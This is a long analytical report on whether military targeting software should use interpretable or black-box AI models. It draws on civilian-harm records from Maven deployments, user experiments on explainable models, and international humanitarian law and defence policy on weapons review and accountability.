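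Lewis and Ilachinski divide misidentification into two kinds. In a misperception, someone mistakes civilians for a threat because of how they look or behave. In a misassociation, someone attaches correct information about a real target to the wrong people. For example, a drone crew may follow a fighter's white pickup, lose it behind a building and start following a different white pickup on the other side.

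A better vehicle classifier could solve only some of this. It could correctly label both pickups "white pickup", and the crew would still attack the wrong one. At checkpoints in Iraq, where US forces caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005, soldiers mostly misread drivers' behaviour rather than the type of vehicle. They shone green lasers at drivers as a warning, some drivers took green to mean "go", and the soldiers fired when the cars kept coming.

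Having time to check often mattered more than recognition. In one case, a helicopter crew saw two figures digging in a road and thought they were planting a bomb. The crew was in no hurry, so it moved to another vantage point and saw that the figures were children. A force that uses faster software to shorten such pauses may endanger more civilians than it protects by gaining a point or two of specificity.

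The other half of the problem is harm to people near a real target. Most of this harm was unexpected, often because someone had walked or driven into the area unnoticed. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest software that watches for such people and alerts the crew. The dangerous mistake for this software is missing a civilian, so a buyer should care most about what share of the people in the area it detects, and should tolerate some false alarms.

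A 2019 attack in Syria shows how hard it is to blame a particular death on a classifier. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and a commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two farm labourers on their way home and took off a third man's arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. There was a vehicle there, so the software may have made no mistake, and people may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the detection.

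The other case is the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed 123 children by one count. According to Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, summarised in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes there by 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the strike to human error. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that some staff had expected the Maven platform to flag outdated intelligence, and that its maker, Palantir, denies responsibility for the underlying data. A more accurate vehicle classifier, whether interpretable or black-box,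 would have made no difference. Software that compared old and new satellite images might have made one, because a playground had appeared at the site.

### Error rates in real systems

Public figures on real targeting software are scarce, and they mostly measure the wrong thing. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell to less than 30 per cent. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, gives similar figures but describes them as the share of tanks identified, and says the lower figure is for snow.

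If that description is right, the figures measure sensitivity and not specificity. Two systems could each find 60 per cent of the tanks while one wrongly flagged 20 tractors and the other 2,000. The figures are also at least two years old, and the software has probably improved. A Ukrainian drone developer gave a more recent estimate in the same article that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged, but this also measures missed targets. No comparable figure for an interpretable system seems to be public, so nobody outside these programmes can fill in the table in this section's example with real numbers.

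Records of civilian harm are an alternative to error rates. Airwars, which documents civilian casualties, has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, and Maven's software arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures from Shabibi's investigation. Airwars recorded 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before the software arrived, compared with 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

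On those rounded figures, the number of harmful strikes rose from about nine to more than 30. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have included about 22 harmful ones, so roughly half of the increase came from striking more often. The rest came from a higher rate of harm per strike. More precise targeting would be expected to lower that rate if nothing else changed, but shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet an earlier standard of near certainty. In the version published by Airwars, *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi notes that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms remains classified. Without such information, nobody can compare strikes that began with a software flag with strikes that didn't.

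A military could compare how often strikes based on each model's targets harmed civilians if it logged which model had flagged each target. CNA tracked the share of strikes that harmed civilians in Afghanistan month by month. In January 2011 it saw the rate rising for several types of operation and alerted the coalition's headquarters. The headquarters changed its procedures, and the rate came down again.

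## Do people catch more errors when they can read the model?

People don't reliably catch more of a model's errors when they can read it. In one large series of experiments, people who could see how a model worked followed its worst mistakes more closely than people who saw only its output. In another, people who actively used a readable model did better than people who got only its answer, but only on an unfamiliar task where they could easily check what the model had detected. If an interpretable model flags more civilian vehicles as targets than a black box does, it can make up for this during an attack only if the people reading it stop enough of the extra mistakes. The experiments with published results described below tested civilians on civilian tasks, so they can show how reading a model might fail to help, but not how many errors a trained operator would catch.

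### A formula for apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. Some versions of the formula used only these two features and others used eight. Participants got the same prediction whether or not they saw the formula, so any difference in their estimates came from being able to see it, not from the model's accuracy.

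In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people with an eight-feature black box did, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added the full amount for every bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. Those with no model gave lower estimates than either group.

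This is close to the case where Rudin expects readability to help, in which a person knows something that the model leaves out. Participants with the two-feature formula could see that it did not use the number of bedrooms, which was shown on their screen, but they still corrected the price less.

A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that all the numbers in the formula had kept people from noticing the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned half the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could read the model again did worse than those who couldn't. The warning improved estimates, and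 the two groups then did about equally well.

Even with the warning, though, the readable model only matched the black box. The warning produced the improvement, and targeting software of either kind could warn the operator when a vehicle is unlike any in the training data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the formula until the user asks for it.

The researchers caution that they tested one kind of model on one task with laypeople. A drone operator with months of practice might be less distracted by a points table than someone seeing a pricing formula for the first time, but the operator may also have much less time.

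### Are interpretable models easier to understand?

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested whether people understand interpretable models better than black boxes. They used two types of each to predict either which Portuguese students were at risk of failing or what houses in King County, Washington, were worth. Participants had to predict a model's output for a particular student or house, and identify the feature that had contributed most to an output. With 160 observations in each group, the researchers found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes, though participants did best with black boxes on both tasks.

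One reason was that people misread the interpretable models. When shown a diagram of a decision tree, they often chose the top question as the most important, whether or not it was. An officer could similarly assume that a vehicle's tracks determined its classification because the tree's first question was about tracks, when the deciding question, about tubes on a raised bed, came three questions later.

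A result like this doesn't prove that the two kinds are equally clear, and someone can understand a model without catching its errors. It also seems to conflict with the first apartment experiment, in which the clear two-feature model was the easiest to predict, perhaps because its formula was small enough to remember. An army can't assume that its operators will understand a model just because engineers class it as interpretable.

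### When users correct the concepts

Concept bottleneck models let a user read a concept score and correct it if it is wrong. Koh and colleagues only simulated such corrections, and *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a larger test that also used labels instead of people. Raising the scores of the concepts that the labels marked as present increased accuracy from 82 to 87 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and from 76 to 83 per cent on bird pictures. Even though the corrections followed the labels, they turned about one in ten correct bird classifications into wrong ones.

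Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, had people make the corrections. In one study, 363 participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. In the other, 342 sorted pictures of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items, two of which the model had got wrong, and received no feedback on their answers during the task. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird.

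| What participants received | Correct on emails (%) | Correct on sparrows (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76 | 73 |
| The model's answer | 81 | 79 |
| The answer and the concepts | 83 | 82 |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83 | 83 |

In neither study did the concepts make people significantly more accurate overall than the answer alone. They did help with some of the model's errors. On emails that the model had misclassified, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the answer. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, reviewers who caught 55 per cent of the black box's false positives would have to catch 70 per cent of the close interpretable model's to break even, so an improvement of this size would fall just short. (The comparison is rough, because the email errors included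 missed frauds as well as false alarms.)

About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left them out of the sparrow results, accuracy among the rest was 86 per cent, only just significantly better than with the answer alone. People who choose to use a tool may be more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because leaving out the inactive participants made no comparable difference in the email study. Participants as a group changed only a third of the concepts that the model had got wrong in the sparrow study, and 22 per cent in the email study.

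Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten pictures of skin conditions with help from a model that got 70 per cent of them right. Seven of the doctors made 93 changes to the concepts, of which only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Those seven were right 78.6 per cent of the time and the other five 78.0 per cent. The changes generally made the concepts more accurate but not the model's diagnoses, apparently because the model weighted the concepts differently from the doctors. The study was small, and it can't show whether seeing the concepts helped, because every doctor saw them.

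Furby and colleagues also had 104 laypeople play blackjack with advice from a model. One version of the model was trained on cards with different-looking aces and sevens, so it often misread the cards in the game, a small case of distribution shift. Among people who could correct that version, those who did chose the right move 84 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for those who didn't. With the accurate version, people who changed concepts did slightly worse than those who didn't. The groups had only 13 members each, and the benefit of corrections was not statistically significant across the whole study. Still, a player who sees an ace on the table and "no ace" on the screen has an obvious error to fix, similarly to an operator who can plainly see a digger arm that the software missed.

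### An experiment with cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a task closer to targeting. It compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public on identifying aircraft by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. Participants decide whether each of ten aircraft belongs to their own country or to an adversary. As in the third apartment experiment, they answer before seeing any advice. They then receive a recommendation from what they believe is either an AI or a human analyst, and may revise their answer.

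The experiment varies the source of the advice, its stated confidence and whether it is correct. It doesn't vary whether the cadets can read the model, so it can't show whether readability would help them. A follow-up could test that fairly easily by showing half of the cadets how the AI scored each of the three features.

Experiments on post-hoc explanations have had mixed results. A reanalysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) found that explanations helped people detect deceptive text. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's output than no explanation did.

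### Wood's case against relying on explanations

The finding that users often gain little fits Wood's argument that explanations mainly help the engineers who design a weapon or work out why it failed, and do much less for the people who use it. He is criticizing the field of explainable AI, where researchers mostly try to make opaque systems explainable.

If a weapon attacks without supervision, nobody can read an explanation while it operates. Wood argues that an explanation beforehand wouldn't be useful either, because nobody knows from what angle, in what light or at what temperature the weapon will encounter each target. A full list of the factors that might affect its output would be too long to use, and a shortened list might leave out the one that matters.

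If a person does supervise the weapon, a brief explanation may omit the cause of a mistake, and a full one may take too long to read or require training in computer science. Wood also fears that explanations could give a force false confidence. It might give its operators one general course and move them freely between systems, or decide that anyone who reads a weapon's explanations carefully can run it. Explainability could then become a formality before deployment.

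Wood would rather have an operator train with one particular system until she can predict what it will do. He compares her to the handler of a military dog, who can't read the dog's mind but knows when it is likely to misbehave. He says he can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, but doubts a written description of them would help a stranger much.

Wood's example of what goes wrong without such familiarity is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. He attributes this to poor teamwork between people, machines and units, and to overconfidence in the ship's combat system. He argues that a more explainable system would not have addressed these problems.

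### Does it apply to models that people can read directly?

Part of Wood's argument applies only when the explanation is separate from the model. The five-line rule list for radar tracks is its own explanation, because it fully specifies what the software will do with any track. A commander who reads before launch that the software labels low, fast aircraft as military can keep the weapon away from a hospital's helicopter route. She still doesn't know which aircraft will appear, but Wood writes that the question is whether people can predict what a system will do given various inputs, and a short rule list is more predictable in that sense than most weapons. The first two apartment experiments also support this use, since people were best at predicting the smallest readable model. For small models of structured data, readability can therefore help with an unsupervised mission, as long as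 someone reads the model before launch.

Wood's argument is much stronger for camera images. Even with a concept bottleneck, a commander can't tell from reading the model when the image network will detect a turret, and detection depends on angles and lighting that Wood says nobody can foresee.

Wood's point about overload applies to every kind of model. The price formula people saw was the model itself, so it was a completely faithful explanation, but it still seems to have distracted them from noticing that an apartment had three bathrooms and only one bedroom. These experiments support his point better than his own examples do.

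The evidence for false confidence is weaker. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they didn't follow it more closely. In the second experiment, confidence didn't differ either. In both studies by Bogani and colleagues, people who had changed concepts were less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only the answer. Seeing the model's wrong concepts may have made them more wary. But Wood's larger worry is that armed forces will cut training or approve weapons too easily, and experiments on individual users don't measure that.

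Training has limits too. A dog handler sees what the dog does and soon learns when she has misjudged it. An operator may get no such feedback, so she could grow familiar with the software without getting better at predicting its mistakes. An update can also change how the software behaves overnight. Operators still need training, but an army can train them on an interpretable model rather than choose between training and interpretability. Wood allows that explanations might help a well-trained team.

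Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, give users a larger role than Wood does, though they don't discuss him. Both work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre. They want systems to remain interpretable to users, and they argue that armed forces need to know what is happening inside the software they buy. They also concede that explainability in object detection often degrades when the data shift, so an operator could lose it when she needs it most.

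*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) complicates Wood's division between engineers and users. The survey puts pilots and operators of advanced military systems in a separate group because they want more technical detail than ordinary users do. Developers also want detail, but to debug and improve the model. The survey's claim about what operators need doesn't establish whether they catch more errors when they get it.

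### Before, during and after an attack

Engineers can read a model to look for faults before an armed force fields it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their own apartment-price formula and saw that it would keep adding $350,000 for each extra bathroom, so they designed apartments that it would misprice. They say detailed debugging would have been harder with a black box.

Experts found the fault in both this evidence and Rudin's chest X-ray example, so neither shows how many faults experts miss. Some prototype networks relied on traces of image compression, and their displays didn't show it. A better test would be to plant known faults in several models and compare how many faults engineers find with a readable version and with a black box.

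The controlled experiments described above are relevant to review during an attack, but their results are mixed. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are more likely to help when users are unsure of the answer, can identify the concepts easily and actually use them. In the sparrow study, people who were unsure of the species could still check the concepts, because the researchers had picked pictures that clearly showed every listed feature. Operators often can't do this with drone video. If a tree hides the place where a turret would be, an operator may be unsure about the vehicle and also unable to check the score for "turret". She is more likely to benefit when the picture is clear but the type of vehicle is new to her. A force could also make her record her own judgment before she sees the software's, though this would take some time for each target.

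After a failure, engineers can read a model to repair it. Furby and colleagues describe an experiment, later repeated by another team, in which people removed faulty concepts from a model after the data had changed. This worked better than removing concepts at random and almost as well as fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples). That could help an army that has few labelled pictures of the enemy's latest camouflage. Wood also accepts that explanations speed up repairs. But the people in these experiments worked on models the researchers knew were faulty. In a war, someone first has to discover from later imagery, wreckage or witnesses that the software has been marking the wrong vehicles.

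## What do the law of armed conflict and military policy require?

No treaty in force requires an armed force to choose an interpretable model over a black box. The law does require people to check a weapon before adopting it, to foresee roughly what an attack will do, and to investigate when an attack goes wrong. Lawyers disagree about how much of a model someone must understand to meet those duties. Military policies add terms such as "understandable" and "traceable", which a black box with good records might satisfy.

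Kwik and Van Engers argued in 2021 that a lack of transparency can itself put a state in breach of the law. They accepted that IHL does not explicitly ban opaque software and thought a new treaty on the subject unlikely in the short term. But several existing duties depend on people being able to foresee how a weapon will behave, so a state that uses a fully opaque system may be unable to meet them.

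### Can reviewers approve a weapon they can't follow?

A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can aim it at a specific military target or control its effects. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of the M-87 Orkan, a rocket system that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. Reviewers can measure how far a rocket lands from its aim point. For a classifier, they would want to know how often it labels civilian objects as military, and in what surroundings.

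The legal standard is unclear. According to the 2021 article, a weapon is not adequately controllable, and is therefore unlawful, if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. Yet the article accepts that IHL doesn't require perfect accuracy, which no weapon has ever had, and cites the view that reviewers should judge overall performance, not an isolated malfunction. A classifier's mistakes are seldom isolated, however, since every copy repeats them. Suppose a network wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian vehicles in every test. Reviewers can foresee the error rate but not which vehicles the network will get wrong. If the law requires them to foresee each mistake, the network fails, and so would almost any classifier for camera images, interpretable or not. If foreseeing the rate is enough, a well-tested black box can pass. Kwik and Van Engers leave this open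 and urge states to consider what numerical standard of reliability they would accept for opaque AI.

Opacity makes the review harder because engineers can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and they can't easily correct a weakness they don't understand. Kwik and Van Engers therefore want interpretability during development, and they would accept either a model that is interpretable from the outset or an explanation added to an opaque one. Rudin wouldn't treat these as equivalent, since an added explanation may not match what the model computed. A reviewer who trusted a wrong explanation could approve a weapon for conditions in which it fails.

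Reviewers can also approve a weapon on conditions, for instance that nobody uses it in towns. Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a set of slides for a military law conference, takes the statement that an AI system is unlawful if it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants and asks what happens if the force uses it in a desert. That depends on whether any civilians are there, so the review has to cover the weapon together with the places where the force intends to use it. A readable model can help reviewers write these conditions. If a rule list shows that the software treats low, fast aircraft as military, a reviewer can add a condition about rescue helicopters. With a neural network, the reviewer would have to discover the problem through testing, and would find it only if somebody thought to test the software on helicopters.

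The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and lawyers disagree about whether states outside it must conduct a formal weapons review. A state that skips the review gains little legally, because an indiscriminate weapon is unlawful whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

### What does a commander have to foresee?

The proportionality rule covers civilian harm that an attack "may be expected to cause". Kwik and Van Engers infer from this wording that the law judges commanders on what they could reasonably foresee. A commander who acts in good faith and on reasonable expectations hasn't broken the rule if bad luck makes the result worse than expected. But she must consider the information available to her, including how the weapon works and what in the surroundings could make it less reliable.

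For artillery, that includes wind, distance and visibility. For a weapon with a classifier, she would also have to consider how many civilians and friendly troops are nearby, how the software reacts to them, and which disguises the enemy is likely to try. She has neither the time nor the expertise to work this out by reading the model just before an attack, and nobody expects her to. Kwik and Van Engers think she needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation she faces, and they cite a suggestion that knowing how inputs affect outputs would probably be enough. A short table of test results by terrain, viewing angle and weather might meet this modest demand without anyone looking inside the model.

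Engineers' findings have to reach the people who use the weapon. During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Investigators found that one of the main causes was too little effort during design to discover the system's weaknesses, so the operators didn't know about them either. The article uses the case to support interpretability during development. The case supports at least the weaker conclusion that developers should look for weaknesses and report them, but more thorough testing might have found the Patriot's weaknesses without a more interpretable system.

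### Investigations and criminal guilt

After an unlawful attack, a state has to find the cause and correct it, or withdraw the weapon if it can't. If other weapons run the same software, it has to correct those too. It must also prosecute people for the most serious violations. Kwik and Van Engers argue that opaque software makes these duties harder to carry out, especially when the weapon destroys itself on impact and leaves little to examine.

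It is difficult to prove at trial what the accused knew. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the prosecution generally has to show that the accused knew the result would follow "in the ordinary course of events". Some legal systems accept less, but the accused must still have been aware of a risk and accepted it. A commander who does not know when her software fails can truthfully deny both, so opaque software could protect people who deliberately avoid finding out.

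The article illustrates the problem of intent with *United States v. Coscia*, in which a trader used an algorithm to manipulate markets by placing false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that the trader had asked for software that would do this. If he had asked only for maximum profit and the software had learned the tactic by itself, he would have been much harder to convict. A military equivalent might be an officer who asks for software that finds as many enemy vehicles as possible and gets a model that has learned to flag everything parked near a barracks.

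In such a case, either a readable model or a test report would help the prosecution. If the officer had received figures showing that the software flagged one in five delivery vans near barracks, she would have known the risk even if nobody could explain the cause. A readable model matters more for the investigation itself, because a test report can show that the software confuses two kinds of vehicle but not why.

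### How opaque is too opaque?

In their 2021 article, Kwik and Van Engers conclude only that "an argument could be made" that a state can't fully comply with IHL while using systems that offer no degree of interpretability. They also recognise weaker kinds of black box, in which people can roughly rank the variables by importance. Few systems that had gone through a serious weapon review would be completely opaque, since the engineers would at least have measured how the outputs change with the inputs. So the argument is a good reason not to buy software on the vendor's word, but it doesn't rule out a neural network that engineers have tested thoroughly and partly analysed.

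The article assesses opacity across the whole system. Models that are each readable may combine into something nobody can follow. An army could buy an interpretable vehicle classifier, feed its output into opaque software that ranks targets, and still have the same legal problem.

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a related position paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, outlines a hypothetical targeting system that would limit how much stays opaque by combining learned models with explicitly represented knowledge. Lawyers could check the explicit part line by line. But if the learned part mistook a bus for an armoured vehicle, the system would apply the legal rules to a false fact.

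### A minimum of each, then performance

In 2021 the two lawyers left open how a state should balance transparency against performance. Their book chapter *Performance or Explainability?* (2023) derives four tenets from legal principles and uses them to form a general guideline for choosing a model. Those principles include the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the duty to minimise risk to civilians, according to a summary by the Asser Institute (2024), a centre for international law in The Hague. The chapter concludes that IHL requires a minimum of both performance and explainability, and that performance should take priority once both minimums are met.

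One can write the rule as

choose the model m with the highest P(m), provided that P(m) ≥ P_min and X(m) ≥ X_min

This rule has the same form as the engineer's problem described by Bertsimas and colleagues, who look for the lowest error within a limit on how hard the model is to read. Because the rule always picks the best performer among the models that are explainable enough, P_min affects only whether the army may use that model, not which model is picked. X_min determines which models are explainable enough to be considered. If it is low, the most accurate black box is usually picked, and if it is high, the black box is excluded however accurate it is. A dispute about whether the law permits a particular black box is therefore likely to become a dispute about X_min.

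The chapter also assumes that improving one quantity may reduce the other. On tasks where Rudin is right that this tradeoff doesn't exist, the rule makes little difference.

### How could anyone measure a minimum of explainability?

An army could count some feature of the model, such as its number of rules. The count is easy to check but doesn't show that an officer can use the rules. Bell and colleagues found that people often misread even a decision tree. Engineers could measure how often a post-hoc explanation agrees with the network, but an explanation can agree nearly every time and still give the wrong reasons, as may have happened when journalists concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

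Testing whether officers can predict the software's mistakes would come closer to what the law is for. Suppose officers study a model, or an explanation of it, and then mark which of 200 new scenes they expect the software to get wrong. It gets 20 wrong. An officer who expects no mistakes is right about 180 scenes. Another officer marks 30 scenes, including 14 that the software gets wrong. She is right about only 178 scenes, but she has predicted 70 per cent of the mistakes. The army should therefore count correctly predicted mistakes and false alarms separately. It should also give some officers only a table of test results. If they do as well as the officers who studied the model or its explanation, that study did not improve the officers' predictions beyond what the table alone would have allowed.

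A black box could pass this test. The operator Wood has in mind has trained with one system until she knows when it is likely to fail. She might foresee 14 of the 20 mistakes without understanding any of the system's calculations. If the law requires only foresight, it's unclear why explainability should have a separate minimum. A separate minimum is easier to justify for investigations, where someone has to find a cause. Engineers could test how well a system allows this by planting faults in it and recording how many an investigator finds in a fixed time.

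A single value of X also hides differences between users. A reviewer may have months and a laboratory, while a commander may have a few hours and an investigator may have some wreckage and a log file. The minimum for performance also varies with the setting, since 95 per cent specificity may be acceptable in an empty desert but not in a town. Kwik has since worked on a toolkit that lists legally relevant factors for developers, buyers, commanders and operators, with guidance on how to evaluate each factor and which ones trade off or become dangerous in combination. This work suggests that a force would have to set its minimums for each weapon and each kind of operation.

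### Should performance come first above the minimum?

One good reason to put performance first is that errors kill people. The Asser Institute points out that a less capable model is less reliable and makes more mistakes, while a less explainable one makes it harder to hold someone legally accountable. Families would presumably rather be spared a mistaken strike than have a clear explanation of it. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) reports that some advocates of military AI go further and promise both more accurate operations and better compliance with the law.

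But giving priority to measured performance can lead to worse performance in war, because an army can measure P only in tests, and explainability is one way to check whether the test results are real. Shaya's radar network would have looked excellent under the rule if judged by its score in familiar scenes, but its accuracy collapsed in new ones. Explainability above the minimum might have revealed that the network was using the ground around the vehicles.

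Whether performance should take priority over explainability also depends on what counts as performance. A duty to minimise risk to civilians supports choosing the model with fewer false positives. It gives much less support to a model that is more accurate because it finds more tanks, though missed tanks may also endanger civilians. A strict priority would let any lead in performance, however small, outweigh any gain in explainability. The priority is easier to defend if "performance" means fewer civilians harmed, demonstrated in the conditions where the force expects to fight.

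### The case for giving explanations more weight

Scott Sullivan, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, wants armed forces to make explainability a priority again. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), he argues that three legal rules require judgments a commander can't make properly without knowing what the software's output is based on.

Sullivan thinks AI is most promising for distinction, where it may well identify ordinary military targets faster and more accurately than people do. He is more doubtful about civilians who may be taking a direct part in the fighting. The US Navy's legal handbook says that international law doesn't define direct participation and tells combatants to make an honest determination from all the relevant facts available. A commander who knows that a repair crew is working beside a road can't tell how much to discount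 the label when a black box classifies a man there as a "fighter". Rudin describes a similar problem for judges, who can't tell how to adjust a COMPAS score.

Sullivan's argument about proportionality is partly about whether military advantage can be calculated at all. A commander has to weigh expected civilian harm against a military advantage that changes with the course of the war, and Germany has said that this advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. If Germany is right, a readable points system for military advantage would be as unsuitable as a neural network. This is a reason for humans to do the weighing, whichever kind of model supplies the facts.

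Sullivan's argument about precautions is that a commander can't easily verify a target without knowing why the software picked it. Whether that's true depends on what evidence the software used. If it flags a vehicle in a video, an analyst can look at the vehicle, or send a second drone, without knowing how the software identified it. If it flags a house because of a pattern in phone records and movements, that pattern may be the only thing to check, and then the analyst does need to see it. Sullivan's argument is therefore stronger for decision-support systems that sift intelligence than for vehicle recognition.

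He also doubts that armed forces gain as much as they expect from black boxes, which may or may not perform better than more explainable models. He suspects that belief in the trade-off and excitement over chatbots after ChatGPT have encouraged governments to build first and leave explainability for later.

### Can testing establish foreseeability alone?

The law already accepts weapons based on statistical evidence. An artillery officer doesn't need to understand the aerodynamics of a shell to know that most rounds will land within a certain distance of the target. On this view, a commander needs to foresee what a classifier will do, and enough testing allows her to do that. Several points in the 2021 article support this view, including the acceptance of imperfect weapons and the suggestion that knowing the inputs and outputs is enough. Holland Michel's point that people can sometimes predict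 what a black box will do without understanding it also supports this view.

Testing a classifier thoroughly is difficult because it must work in so many conditions. To be 95 per cent confident that it wrongly flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in 100, engineers need to test it on about 300 civilian vehicles without a mistake, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That result holds only for surroundings like those in the test. Five kinds of scenery, four kinds of weather and six viewing angles make 120 combinations, and testing each one separately would take 36,000 vehicles. A large army could manage that, perhaps with the help of simulation. But covering different types of camouflage would multiply the total again, and the enemy can invent a new type after the tests are over.

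Reading a model can shorten the list of tests when the inputs are structured. The invented rule list for radar tracks doesn't use the weather, so weather can affect its output only by distorting the measured speed, height or position. Engineers can test the radar for those distortions without testing the classifier. This doesn't work for camera images, because the part that finds the features is opaque even in an interpretable design. That part needs the same tests as a black box, so the argument that testing is enough is strongest for images.

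Testing alone is weakest after something has gone wrong. Engineers can reproduce a failure until they know roughly when it happens, and forbid use of the weapon in those conditions. This might satisfy the duty to prevent a repetition. But it would be slow if the weapon had attacked a type of vehicle nobody had thought to test, in conditions nobody had recorded.

### What do military policies ask for?

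The "Explainability and Traceability" principle in NATO's first AI strategy requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". "Appropriately" could mean that an operator can follow the model's reasoning, or only that an engineer can inspect the records. According to the Lieber Institute article, NATO's revised strategy recommits the alliance to its principles but sets no goals for making AI explainable.

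American policy emphasizes records and training. HCSS's *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025) notes that the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. The "traceable" principle requires relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and it requires auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and trained operators can readily understand the interface. A clear screen can meet the interface requirement even if the network behind it is opaque.

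In November 2023 the United States and other countries adopted a Political Declaration on the military use of AI, which isn't legally binding. It commits them to "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. Sullivan rightly objects that this covers what goes into a model but not the model itself. A ministry could keep a complete record of every training image and still not know why the network classifies a well-drilling lorry as a rocket launcher.

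The British Ministry of Defence comes closer to setting a design requirement. JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI, implements principles that include "understanding". The relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and developers must make the means of understanding an explicit part of the design. An interpretable model would be an obvious way to comply, but a saliency map, a training course or a thorough test report might also count.

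All of these are policies that a government or an alliance can change without a new treaty. A defence ministry that wants an interpretable model would do better to require one in the contract.

### Explainability in the UN drafts

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. A group of government experts drafted elements for a possible new instrument. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. Under the draft, states should also use realistic testing and training to make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The draft calls for understandable interfaces between people and machines and would prevent a weapon from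 significantly changing its own mission settings through learning in the field. It doesn't mention explainability, so it is consistent with the view that testing can be enough.

*CCW Report*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records complaints from some participants that the draft had dropped previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. By July 2026 a new draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how these weapons operate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed this in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It described these requirements, together with the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, as putting the prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The July wording was not final,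 as UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further revision dated 3 September. A UN transcript records that the experts adopted their final report by consensus the next day.

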